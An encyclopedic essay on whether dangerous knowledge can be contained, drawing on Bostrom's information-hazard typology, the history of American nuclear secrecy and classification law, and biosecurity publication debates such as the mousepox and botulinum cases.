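# Whether Dangerous Knowledge Can Be Kept Secret Indefinitely

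## What it means to contain knowledge, and how it gets out

Containing dangerous knowledge means preventing people from learning true information that could help someone do great harm. States try to do this by classifying documents, and scientists by not publishing results. Governments have also tried to take material back after its release, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) leave hazardous subjects out of their systems' training text. Most secrets matter only for a limited time, as the date of an invasion does until the invasion begins, but lasting containment has no planned end. It is unclear whether anyone can achieve it, especially if AI systems can work out for themselves what people have withheld.

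### Harm from what is true

The danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes a company's false assurance to patients that a cancer-causing drug is safe, and propaganda to the extent that it works by deceiving people. The remedy for a false claim is to correct it, but an accurate blueprint contains no error to correct, so anyone who wants to prevent the harm has to limit who gets the blueprint or what those people can do with it.

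The term "information hazard" is easy to misuse, and a post written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies large-scale risks, tries to clarify it. A hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. But there must be some specific reason to expect harm. Without one, the post recommends "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to, say, all biological research. Some readers also think the term covers only knowledge that harms the person who learns it, such as a film spoiler. It does include those cases, but governments worry about the ones in which one person learns something and other people are harmed.

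### What there is to know about a bomb

A country can have some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon and lack the rest. To make a fission bomb, which the United States first did in the wartime Manhattan Project, someone needs to know that it is possible, and needs the physical principle, certain measured quantities, a design, the craft skill to carry out the design, and the materials. These became openly available at different times and in an order that few people would guess.

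The principle behind the atomic bomb was public before the American project to build one got under way in 1940. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the government's official account of the project, recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that scientists around the world already knew that neutrons split uranium, that the splitting releases enormous energy, and that a chain reaction might follow. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people responded to the discovery in 1939, it was "common knowledge" even among non-specialists that a bomb had come closer.

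Nobody knew whether the physics would lead to a usable weapon. The historian of science Shapin (2021) notes in *Loose Talk* that many physicists on both sides of the war thought a bomb was impossible or would drain too many wartime resources. Hiroshima, which Smyth calls "the great disclosure", settled the question. The simple fact that a bomb would work had stayed unknown for years after the physics appeared in the journals. Bostrom would call that fact an idea hazard, a risk from a general idea even without details, as opposed to a data hazard such as a blueprint. Two months before Hiroshima, a group of Manhattan Project scientists argued in *The "Franck Report"* (1945) that if the United States held off from showing the bomb, other nations would enter the race only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work".

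Measured quantities, such as the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, are facts of nature. Arvin Quist uses this example in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of his manual on American classification, and points out that competent scientists with the right materials and equipment can find the number for themselves. Designs differ from measured quantities because there are usually several workable ways to exploit a quantity that has only one value. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the work had consisted of hundreds of separate problems. "We hit one way", he said of the solutions, and he thought other nations could find theirs if they spent the money, labour and time.

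Most of the knowledge mentioned so far is explicit, but craft skill is largely tacit. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes this distinction from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and send it without meeting. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be; people gain it through practice or by working beside someone who has it. The chemist Michael Polanyi, whose work gave rise to the concept, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis (2013), *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). Carrigan gives the example of Iran's uranium programme, whose engineers had the information and materials for their centrifuges but still wrecked many machines before they traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts.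 Experts also underestimate tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

Materials are not knowledge, though arguments about secrecy often confuse the two. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, written by American advisers on the international control of atomic energy, distinguished them. It said that the American monopoly lay in both knowledge and physical facilities, and that handing over some of the theory would not move any bombs, plants or stockpiles. Secrecy can protect facts and designs, but a state needs other tools, such as the export controls Quist names, to keep ore and machinery from a rival.

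The Smyth Report shows that some layers of knowledge about a weapon can be public while others stay secret. The American government released it days after Hiroshima. It covered the basic physics, the organisation of the work, the main ways of making the explosive material and a bare outline of the weapon. It left out the workings of key plant equipment and a nuclear measurement that had nearly kept the plutonium factory at Hanford from running. Shapin reports that it sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. The officials in charge of secrecy had also wanted a public account. They reasoned that so many people had worked on the project that complete silence was hopeless, and that an official version would set a limit on what anyone could say.

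People who keep a secret can also misjudge which part of it others will struggle to acquire. Groves told Congress that the biggest American secret was the skill of the country's workers and managers, and that no other nation would acquire it "in a hurry", but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Four different aims

Someone who says "it should have been kept secret" may wish that nobody had made the discovery, that the discoverer had not published it, that fewer people had been allowed to read it, or that someone would now take it down. These aims apply at different stages, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

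The most thorough way to contain knowledge is never to discover it, since no one can steal or leak a result that does not exist. Bostrom distinguishes this approach, in which a society simply invests less in discovering certain things, from bans, censorship and secrecy. He gives the example of Bill Joy, who in 2000 proposed that researchers give up selected lines of work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. But such a decision binds only those who make it, so a laboratory that declines to run an experiment cannot stop a laboratory in another country from running it.

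Researchers can contain knowledge by not publishing a result they already have. The physicists who saw the possibility of a chain reaction in the late 1930s chose to withhold some of their findings before any government told them to. At that stage only a handful of people have the knowledge, so it is easy to keep secret if they all agree to do so.

Classification limits who may read information. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how a government gives information a designation such as "Secret" and then restricts access to it through physical security and a rule that readers must need the information for their work. This suits knowledge that an organisation has to use. The Manhattan Project had to do research and tell its staff a good deal, so the army gave each person only what his or her task required. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy whose book Shapin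 reviews, guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon.

By the time anyone tries to remove released information, strangers already have copies, and the attempt itself reveals something. When American physicists outside the weapons programme began to write popular articles on the bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge, saw that striking out a passage would confirm that it held a real secret, while approving the text would seem to confirm its contents. It therefore settled on "no comment". Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

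### Four ways out

Every additional person who reads a secret is one more who might leak it, deliberately or by accident. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, admitted that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942 and had passed it crucial secrets of the bomb project, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service. In 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler mislaid an extract from a secret history of the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and searchers who took the sleeping car apart never found it.

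People can infer a secret from missing information as well as from what remains visible. Scientific Russia's *Russian Physicist Georgy Flyorov Was Born in 1913* describes how Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. The Western scientists' results were still hidden, but he concluded from the missing articles that they were working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

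Republication means copying information that is already public. The Smyth Report carried no copyright restrictions, and a Russian translation quickly followed. A writer can also gather scattered public facts in one place, as those popular articles did. Such a text contains nothing new, but it may still pose what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it saves an ill-intentioned reader the search.

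Independent rediscovery needs no contact with the secret or with anyone who holds it. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained this to a Senate committee in February 1946. If he thinks of a number and refuses to tell it, nobody can ever find it out. But if he refuses to tell someone a fact of nature, he is only declining to help, and his silence may annoy them but "cannot keep you in ignorance". One kind of rediscovery is rederivation, in which someone reasons to the result from public knowledge. Guards, vetting and locked cabinets do nothing to prevent rederivation, because the person doing it has never been near them.

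In practice, knowledge gets out by several routes at once, which makes it hard to explain afterwards why any one secret failed. Soviet physicists had Fuchs's documents, the Smyth Report, the proof from Hiroshima that the bomb worked, and their own considerable ability. The University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)* credits his espionage with saving them at least a year. Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much spies or publications had helped them, and suspected that both mattered little compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success.

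### Delay and permanence

Hardly anyone who knew the physics expected the American monopoly to last. The Franck Report estimated that secrecy could protect the country for no more than a few years. It said rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The advisers of 1946 expected the monopoly to end in five to twenty years. The scientists and advisers were all estimating a delay, but they still thought it mattered how long it lasted and what the country did with it.

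Keeping dangerous knowledge secret can be worthwhile even if it eventually gets out. Suppose, for illustration, that once the knowledge is out, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Keeping it secret for ten years then avoids a risk of just under 10 percent over that decade. If nothing else changes, the same yearly risk begins when the secret gets out, and the catastrophe will very probably still happen eventually. But if people spend the ten years building defences that cut the yearly chance to 0.2 percent, the risk over the following century is about 18 percent instead of about 63 percent.

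The value of the delay therefore depends largely on how people use it. The Franck scientists wanted to use it to reach an international agreement or, failing that, to disperse American cities and industry, but they conceded that a country unaware of the danger might waste the years. After 1945 there was a public debate, and a law put atomic energy under civilian control, but there was no international agreement. A state that is ahead can also use the delay to make new discoveries while the old ones leak out, though Bostrom warns that this may hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. Ridenour thought that a country could stay ahead in science without secrecy. Because nobody can hide a fact of nature for ever, he wanted the United States to leave scientific information unclassified and rely on scientists who could discuss it freely. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* recounts that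 he called this policy "security by achievement". For weapon designs, he thought that concealment was useful too.

By 1962, Smyth did not think it very important whether continued secrecy might have held other countries back by a few months, or even a year or two. He noted that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly although Washington had released no official information on it. But he was defending his own report, and he was considering only short delays to a weapon that required an enormous industrial effort. The 1946 advisers thought that all the theory the United States could hand over might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, in a programme that would take many years anyway. When the need for skill and materials already slows a rival this much, keeping the facts secret adds little delay. Secrecy would have to add far more delay for a weapon that someone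 could make from written instructions and ordinary supplies.

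## Which kinds of hazardous information can be contained

Dangerous knowledge that fits in a sentence is much harder to contain than knowledge that fills a book. Bostrom's 2011 typology is a common starting point for sorting such knowledge. He wanted to show how many ways true information can do harm, and he did not ask which of them anyone could prevent. His categories still help with that question because some describe the form in which knowledge passes from one person to another.

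### Bostrom's two lists

Bostrom classifies hazards by their mode of transfer and, separately, by their effect. Three of his six modes are data, ideas and attention, and the others are templates, signaling and evocation. A template is an example that others can imitate, such as the way a company organises its work. Signaling is behaviour that reveals something about the person doing it. Evocation is a way of presenting something, such as a vivid description, that stirs up feelings a dry account would not.

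Bostrom sorts the effects into six groups. Information can strengthen an adversary, damage markets and social norms, lead people into error, or spoil something they value, such as suspense. It can also make computer systems fail or serve a harmful purpose, and it can add to the general progress that makes new harms possible. Each hazard can be classified by both mode and effect, so a stolen blueprint is a data hazard that strengthens an adversary. Including subtypes, Bostrom names more than thirty hazards, most of them unrelated to mass casualties.

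Two of the effects matter most for catastrophic misuse. An enemy hazard arises when a rival becomes stronger by learning something. Bostrom suggests that the United States might choose not to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more from the weapons. A development hazard arises when progress gives people in general new ways to do harm. His example is basic physics in the decades before the Second World War, which laid the foundations for the atomic bomb even though many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery.

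To contain an enemy hazard, a country must keep its knowledge from particular rivals for as long as they remain rivals. A development hazard is far harder to contain, because the people who might cause the harm include strangers, careless researchers and people not yet born.

Even against a single rival, secrecy may work only up to a point. Bostrom speculates that weapons come in "generations" and that a country may be unable to keep a secret lead of more than about one generation over its enemy. Suppose research adds *r* generations to the lead each year and leaks remove a fixed share *k* of the lead each year. The lead then settles at *r*/*k*, so a country that doubles its research doubles its lead. But if leaks increase very steeply once the lead passes one generation, the lead stays near one generation however fast the country works, and extra research only speeds up the arms race that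 Bostrom warns about. Bostrom gives no data on which case is more realistic.

### Long secrets and short ones

How well people can contain a piece of information depends on how much they have to hide, how many people have to know it, whether an outsider can infer it, and whether anyone can withdraw it after release.

Data hazards are the hardest kind of hazardous information to leak or guess. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Nobody memorizes a long genetic sequence, passes it on in conversation or guesses it. Genetic sequences use four letters, so even a sequence of 100 letters has 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, possible versions. A thief who steals half of a blueprint may still lack the essential parts.

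Length protects information less than it seems to. A text file of 10,000 letters takes up about ten kilobytes, so a thief with access to it can copy it in an instant. If the data describe something in nature, anyone with a sample can read them again. The number of people who know also cannot be cut to zero. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) argues for limiting dangerous information, but accepts that some experts have to keep it, since a society needs doctors who understand poisons and technicians who understand bombs. It leaves open how many experts that should be.

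A hazardous idea can be short enough to fit on one line, such as the idea of using fission to make a bomb. Bostrom points out that such an idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to work out the rest. How much the holders have to hide therefore depends on who might hear it. The idea of a fission bomb brings a layman hardly any closer to building one, but it may be enough for a laboratory full of nuclear physicists to start a programme. Guards also can't stop people from leaving with an idea in their heads, and no one can make them forget it.

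The smallest secret about a technology is whether it works, since the answer is only a yes or no. Bostrom counts a demonstration that something is possible as valuable information in itself, because it makes others more likely to try to copy the achievement and succeed. The United States revealed that an atomic bomb worked by using one at Hiroshima, without any document leaking, though the explosion did not show other governments how to build one.

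Learning that a weapon can work may change a government's decision about whether to build one. Suppose a government values a new weapon at four times the cost of the programme, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that any such weapon can work. The expected return is 0.8 times the cost, so the government stays out. After another country has used the weapon, that chance is close to 100 percent and the expected return rises to nearly four times the cost, provided that the government believes its own engineers can build it. Scientists who might have taken a run of failed experiments as a sign that the goal was impossible also now know that they should try another method.

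A state can avoid this kind of disclosure only by giving up much of what the weapon is for. It cannot deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy does not know about, and it cannot bomb a city without showing that the bomb works. Some other capabilities can stay secret while in use. An army that can read its enemy's ciphers may go on doing so for years if it takes care not to act too obviously on what it reads.

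With an attention hazard, the information is already public, and defenders have to hide their interest in it. If an adversary is considering 200 ways to do harm, of which only one works, and each takes a month to investigate, the search will take about 100 months on average. A list of ten that includes the right one cuts this to five or six months. Defenders write such lists to learn where they are weakest, but a better list would also be more useful to an attacker. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defence against viral attack, which may suggest to an adversary that viruses make especially good weapons. Hiding this interest is difficult because planners, doctors and legislators all have to discuss the danger, and outsiders can see which vaccines a government buys.

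The remaining modes matter less for catastrophic misuse. A rival could use the organisation of a weapons programme as a template, for instance by copying the outline in the Smyth Report. But an outsider would learn only part of what makes an organisation succeed, because most of it is in the habits of the staff. Signaling covers cases like Flyorov's inference from the missing articles. Evocation may affect whether someone wants to do harm, but it does not make them more capable of it.

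The table gives an answer for each mode, with demonstration in its own row. The answers are judgements, because Bostrom does not rate the modes this way and nobody has measured them.

| Mode | What the holders must hide | Who must know it | Can outsiders infer it? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Long, exact details | A few specialists | Not by guessing, but they may be able to measure it again in nature | Only before outsiders make copies |
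| Idea | A sentence or two | Everyone who works on it | Often, from public science | No |
| Idea shown by demonstration | The fact that it works | Nobody outside the project, until someone uses it | They only have to watch | No |
| Attention | Interest in a public subject | Everyone who plans defences | Yes, from spending, debate or sudden silence | No, and trying may attract more notice |
| Template | A whole way of working | The staff | In part, from results and former staff | Hardly, once others have copied it |
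| Signaling | Revealing behaviour | Those who behave that way | Yes | No |
| Evocation | A way of telling something | The author and the audience | Rarely | Only before the vivid version spreads |

Only data hazards look promising for long-term containment, and mainly when few people need the data and it cannot also be obtained from nature. Invented designs meet the second condition better than the genetic sequences of natural organisms do. Bostrom notes that the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are already public, so it is too late to withhold them.

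### No clear boundary in biology

An organisation that wants to withhold dangerous data must first decide which data are dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biologists cannot simply list the information that is useful only for harm and release everything else. Research on how a common medicine works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it, while an alarming result may prompt others to prepare a defence. Much biological knowledge also builds in small steps on what is already public, so there may be no single result at which it becomes dangerous.

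The 2014 US policy that Lewis and colleagues discuss covered research only if it involved both an organism from a set list and one of seven kinds of experiment. They agree that regulated work needs clear limits, but find it easy to imagine research outside these limits that would produce hazardous information.

The danger also depends on who might use the information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build nuclear weapons, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. A biological result may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but useless to a terrorist who lacks the equipment and skill. This affects whether secrecy is worth attempting. Lewis and colleagues think people can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the only plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know it already or will find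 it. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery is risky, since many of them would never have made it.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is more hazardous if it is hard to find, and less so if many other pieces are still missing. Suppose a group needs three pieces and has a 50 percent chance of finding each of two and a 1 percent chance of finding the third. If the chances are independent, it has a 0.25 percent chance of finding all three. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises that to 0.5 percent, while publishing the hard one raises it to 25 percent. An organisation that can guard only a few pieces should therefore guard the hardest to find. But the hardest piece is sometimes a practical skill or a technique with many uses, and such a technique is difficult to keep from the people who need it for good purposes.

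A result can become more dangerous over time, for instance when a technique it depends on becomes much cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to consider likely future trends as well as the present hazard. A sequence that seems safe to publish this year will still be public when more people can use it.

### Deciding whom to tell

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared the paper would help someone make a smallpox virus that the vaccine could not stop. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Other scientists at the researchers'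 institution thought the outcome had been predictable. If so, withholding the paper would have hidden little from experts, though it might have stopped others from learning of the idea.

In 2013 scientists described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. For that reason, the journal let them publish without releasing the genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups able to work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made the mistaken claims harder to check. But the correction came after the strains were shared with other laboratories, so the case is better evidence against total secrecy than for full publication.

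Lewis and colleagues regard the toxin as a possible weapon of terror but not a likely cause of global catastrophe, and think that at least limited disclosure may have been the better choice. They would demand stronger reasons for releasing the mousepox result, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to look for hazards before doing the work, because a public dispute over a finished paper draws attention to its contents. Scientists should then ask how much the result would help people with good and bad intentions, and release it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad ones. For example, they might check the identity of anyone who requests the details, or avoid spelling out a possible misuse. But there may be no way to help only the right people. Withholding the H5N1 bird flu results from terrorists would also have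 withheld them from those who monitor wild strains. Lewis and colleagues also concede that obscure information may not stay obscure as scientific literature becomes easier to use.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports similar support among participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks for sharing general insights widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. This approach suits data hazards, where most of the danger is in the details. It gives much less protection against idea hazards, because the general insight being shared may be the dangerous part.

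### Rival typologies and missing numbers

The same difficulty affects a classification by Alexey Turchin, who writes on threats to human survival. *Informational hazards* distinguishes technical information, ideas about possible future risks, ideas that change what people value, and attention. Turchin would keep dangerous technical details secret but discuss risks and strategy in public, arguing that defenders need a full list of dangers while an attacker needs the technique for only one. This is reasonable when the technique is the hard part, but when the hard part is noticing that something could be a weapon at all, a public list of risks gives an attacker much of what they need.

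Turchin also suggested that so much hazardous information is already public that it would be difficult to make matters worse. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that groups trying to make biological weapons have historically struggled even with a viable pathogen, and that a published influenza genome solves none of their other problems. If the commenter is right, the unpublished information is still worth protecting.

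Anders Sandberg, one of Lewis's co-authors, classifies hazards mainly by whom they harm. Liu and Writer summarise his 2020 lecture in *Can knowledge hurt you*. Direct hazards harm the person who learns something. State-of-mind hazards harm someone by spoiling a useful condition, such as ignorance of a book's ending. External hazards enable someone to harm others, through malice or incompetence. Liu and Writer's example is a simpler way of making fentanyl, which someone published anonymously online in the 1990s and which illegal laboratories then used to produce much more of the drug. Sandberg's scheme makes it easy to set aside hazards that affect only the reader, but it puts a blueprint and a one-line idea in the same class, although they differ greatly in how easy they are to contain.

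*We summarized the top info hazard articles* includes a typology for biology that separates new ideas from details of how to carry them out, and malicious people from careless ones. The second distinction matters for secrecy because a malicious reader gains from learning about a danger, while a careless researcher may need to learn about it in order to avoid it, as the Australian government argued in the mousepox case.

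None of these schemes includes probabilities. Bostrom says he does not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Turchin defines the value of a public statement as the improvement in humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, minus the added risk from those who would misuse it, but he does not estimate either. Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb and recommend caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. A journal editor who follows all this advice still has no estimate of how long a withheld result will stay secret. Two genetic sequences of equal length could have the same entries in every column of the table, yet one might stay secret for decades while the other gets out within a year because hundreds of laboratories already store the organism.

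## State secrecy: classification and compartmentalization of nuclear knowledge

The best-documented attempt to keep scientific knowledge secret for decades is the American effort to control information about nuclear weapons, which began during the Second World War and continues today. *Restricted Data* (Wellerstein, 2021) traces its history from the late 1930s and raises the same difficulty as Ridenour, that scientists elsewhere can rediscover a fact of nature but not a military plan. The American government nevertheless protected both in much the same way.

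### How officials make something secret

The United States had hardly any system for keeping secrets until the 1940s, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of essays on Wellerstein's book. The country now has an elaborate system, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most government secrets.

Only the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and officials who hold written authority can classify new information. The official must find that the government owns, produced or controls the information, and that it belongs to one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or weapons of mass destruction. The official must also have good reason to expect that its release would damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. An official in serious doubt must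 leave the information unclassified, and basic research with no clear link to national security cannot be classified.

The official then chooses a level based on the harm that release would cause: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Other staff apply these decisions instead of making their own. Someone who summarises a Secret report, for example, copies its markings or looks up the subject in a classification guide, a manual of what to protect and at what level. The Federation of American Scientists put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when the order came out. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

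To read classified nuclear information, a person needs official clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. In *Secrets*, Bernstein describes working at Los Alamos as a young physicist in the summer of 1957. FBI agents questioned his friends and neighbours before he received a Q clearance, which all technical staff needed. Once he was inside, nobody told him anything, including what he was supposed to be doing, so he and an office-mate worked on a physics problem of their own. Later that summer he stood beside a bomb on its test tower in Nevada, heard a pump running and wondered why, but did not ask because he had no need to know.

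The US executive order on classification states that "No information may remain classified indefinitely". The official who classifies information sets a date for the secrecy to end, normally within ten years and at most 25. Records of historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency exempts them, and exemptions can extend the secrecy to 50 or 75 years. But the "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" are exempt from the 50-year limit, and an agency can seek approval to keep specific information secret beyond 75 years, so the secrets most useful for mass killing can be kept almost indefinitely.

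Officials still treat leaked information as classified, and they may refuse to say whether a document exists if its existence is itself secret. People who leak can lose their jobs or go to prison. After secret assessments of the war in Ukraine spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023, Jack Teixeira pleaded guilty to keeping and passing on defence information. But *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, notes that a public trial may confirm the leaked secret or expose others, so agencies often settle for internal discipline. The whole classification system cost $8.8 billion in the 2009 financial year, not counting the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

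### Secret from birth

Ordinary classification requires an official's decision, and it applies only to information in the government's hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 dropped both conditions for nuclear weapons. It created the category of Restricted Data, which in the 1954 wording covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, and it stays secret until the government removes it from the category. The rule applies equally to a weapons designer, a professor and an engineer in a private company.

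Suppose a physicist with no government contract discovers something important about nuclear weapons. Under the ordinary classification rules, she could publish it, because no official has classified it or has the authority to. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, her discovery is Restricted Data from the moment she makes it, even if no one in the government knows about her work.

A researcher may not know that her own work is classified. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company on using lasers for fusion power, applied for three patents and learned that his work was classified. Weapons scientists had already had the same ideas, but their work was secret, so Brueckner could argue that his invention was independent and perhaps the first. He filed a dozen more applications, and he and the government eventually reached a compromise.

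The legal category of restricted data might never have existed. Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, preferred to control nuclear materials rather than documents. But early in 1946, while a congressional committee was drafting the Atomic Energy Act, Groves, who had been in charge of wartime secrecy, leaked information about a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, thinks this leak may have decided the matter. In a 1948 book on the control of atomic energy, J. R. Newman and B. S. Miller compared the Act's information section to the fears of a tribe that walls up the image of its war god in case someone copies it.

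Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country, but prosecutors tend to use the older Espionage Act. In 2008, for example, the government accused Ben-Ami Kadish of giving Israel about 150 documents, some containing nuclear Restricted Data, and brought espionage charges against him.

### Badges, spies and an official history

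The methods behind the 1946 law came from the war. Physicists at first voluntarily withheld their own papers on fission, and the Manhattan Project then imposed formal rules. Even the government's interest in an atomic bomb was Top Secret, and Wellerstein notes that the penalty for revealing it could in principle be death.

At Los Alamos, the colour of a badge showed how much its wearer was allowed to learn. Security staff wore yellow and could enter the technical areas but not receive classified information. Clerks and warehouse workers wore blue and knew names and schedules. Technicians and secretaries wore red and might know a lot about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. White badges gave the widest access, and Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for everyone who had one.

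Compartmentalization does little to prevent leaks, but it limits how much each leak reveals. Suppose a project employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy is then 63 percent, and if everyone knows everything, that is also the chance of losing the whole secret. If the secret is instead divided into ten parts, each known to a different 100 people, the chance of losing at least one part is still 63 percent, but the chance of losing all ten falls below one in a billion. However, somebody has to fit the parts together. If twenty people see all ten, there is a 2 percent chance that at least one of them is a spy, and this accounts for nearly all the risk of losing the complete secret.

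Groves's compartmentalization rules could keep a factory worker from learning what the factory was for, but they offered much less protection against a scientist like Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, whose work required him to understand the weapon.

The project's leaders also decided to publish some of what they knew. Smyth's official history is dated 1 July 1945, before the first test, and Bernstein explains that Groves wanted it partly to account for the project's enormous spending. According to Wellerstein, scientific, military and political leaders personally lobbied the president to release it, and no other country has done anything similar.

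Some readers complained that Smyth had given away the secret of the bomb. Bernstein thinks he mainly revealed how hard it is to make the material for one, since he discusses plutonium production at length but not how the plutonium bomb was set off. According to Wellerstein, whom Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote, the public learned about administrative decisions and basic physics, but not about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that officials most wanted to protect. This division was sensible, because a foreign physicist could have worked out the basic physics anyway. But Smyth's account of production had some value to a rival. Soviet bomb designers read the book, which appeared in Russian in late 1946, and learned from it which ways of making the material had worked.

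### The monopoly ends

The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima and sooner than advisers in 1946 had expected. If Fuchs's espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or more, it shortened the American monopoly by at least a fifth. Without it, the monopoly might have lasted until late 1950 or beyond.

Soviet engineers had stolen American documents, but they still had to build their own reactors and plants. Even where they had full American details, they had to establish the properties of their own solder, washers and glues. Britain also had trouble making its own bomb, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

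Washington did not relax its secrecy after the monopoly ended. In the spring of 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew him well, says that nobody was more scrupulous about Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless decided that an article on the subject by someone like Bethe was a revelation in itself, and insisted that several thousand copies and the printing plates be destroyed.

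### Atoms for Peace

Nuclear power gave the government a reason to release information. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the following year. The new version let private industry receive Restricted Data. It also allowed the commission to declassify data if release posed no "undue risk" to the common defence, whereas the 1946 law had required that release do no harm at all. The commission was also directed to encourage the exchange of scientific and technical information.

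The policy depended on distinguishing safe knowledge for power stations from dangerous knowledge for weapons. Wilson describes that distinction as unstable because so much peaceful technology also had military uses. In some areas there was little left to protect. American, British and Soviet scientists presented their secret work on controlled fusion at a conference in Geneva in 1958, and according to Bernstein, the Russians had more to teach the Americans than to learn from them.

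In other areas the knowledge really was dangerous, and it spread through people as well as documents. Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, at the end of the war and set him to work in 1946 on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. He had never seen one, but his design was vastly more efficient than the American wartime attempt. The Soviet Union released him in 1956. At a meeting in the Netherlands the next year, he realised that his design was far better than anything on show, and he joined the industry. The centrifuges in Iran's enrichment programme are modified versions of his design, which spread despite American classification and his internment by the Soviet Union.

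### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no clearance to see Restricted Data. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key idea behind the weapon with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Morland used what he learned to draw what he believed was the inside of a hydrogen bomb. His drawings were accurate enough that the government went to court to stop publication.

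American courts almost never allow the government to ban a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. A federal district judge in Wisconsin found that Morland's article met this test and blocked its publication. He reasoned that the right to free speech could not protect information that could end life and free speech with it. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has directly considered information that is born secret.

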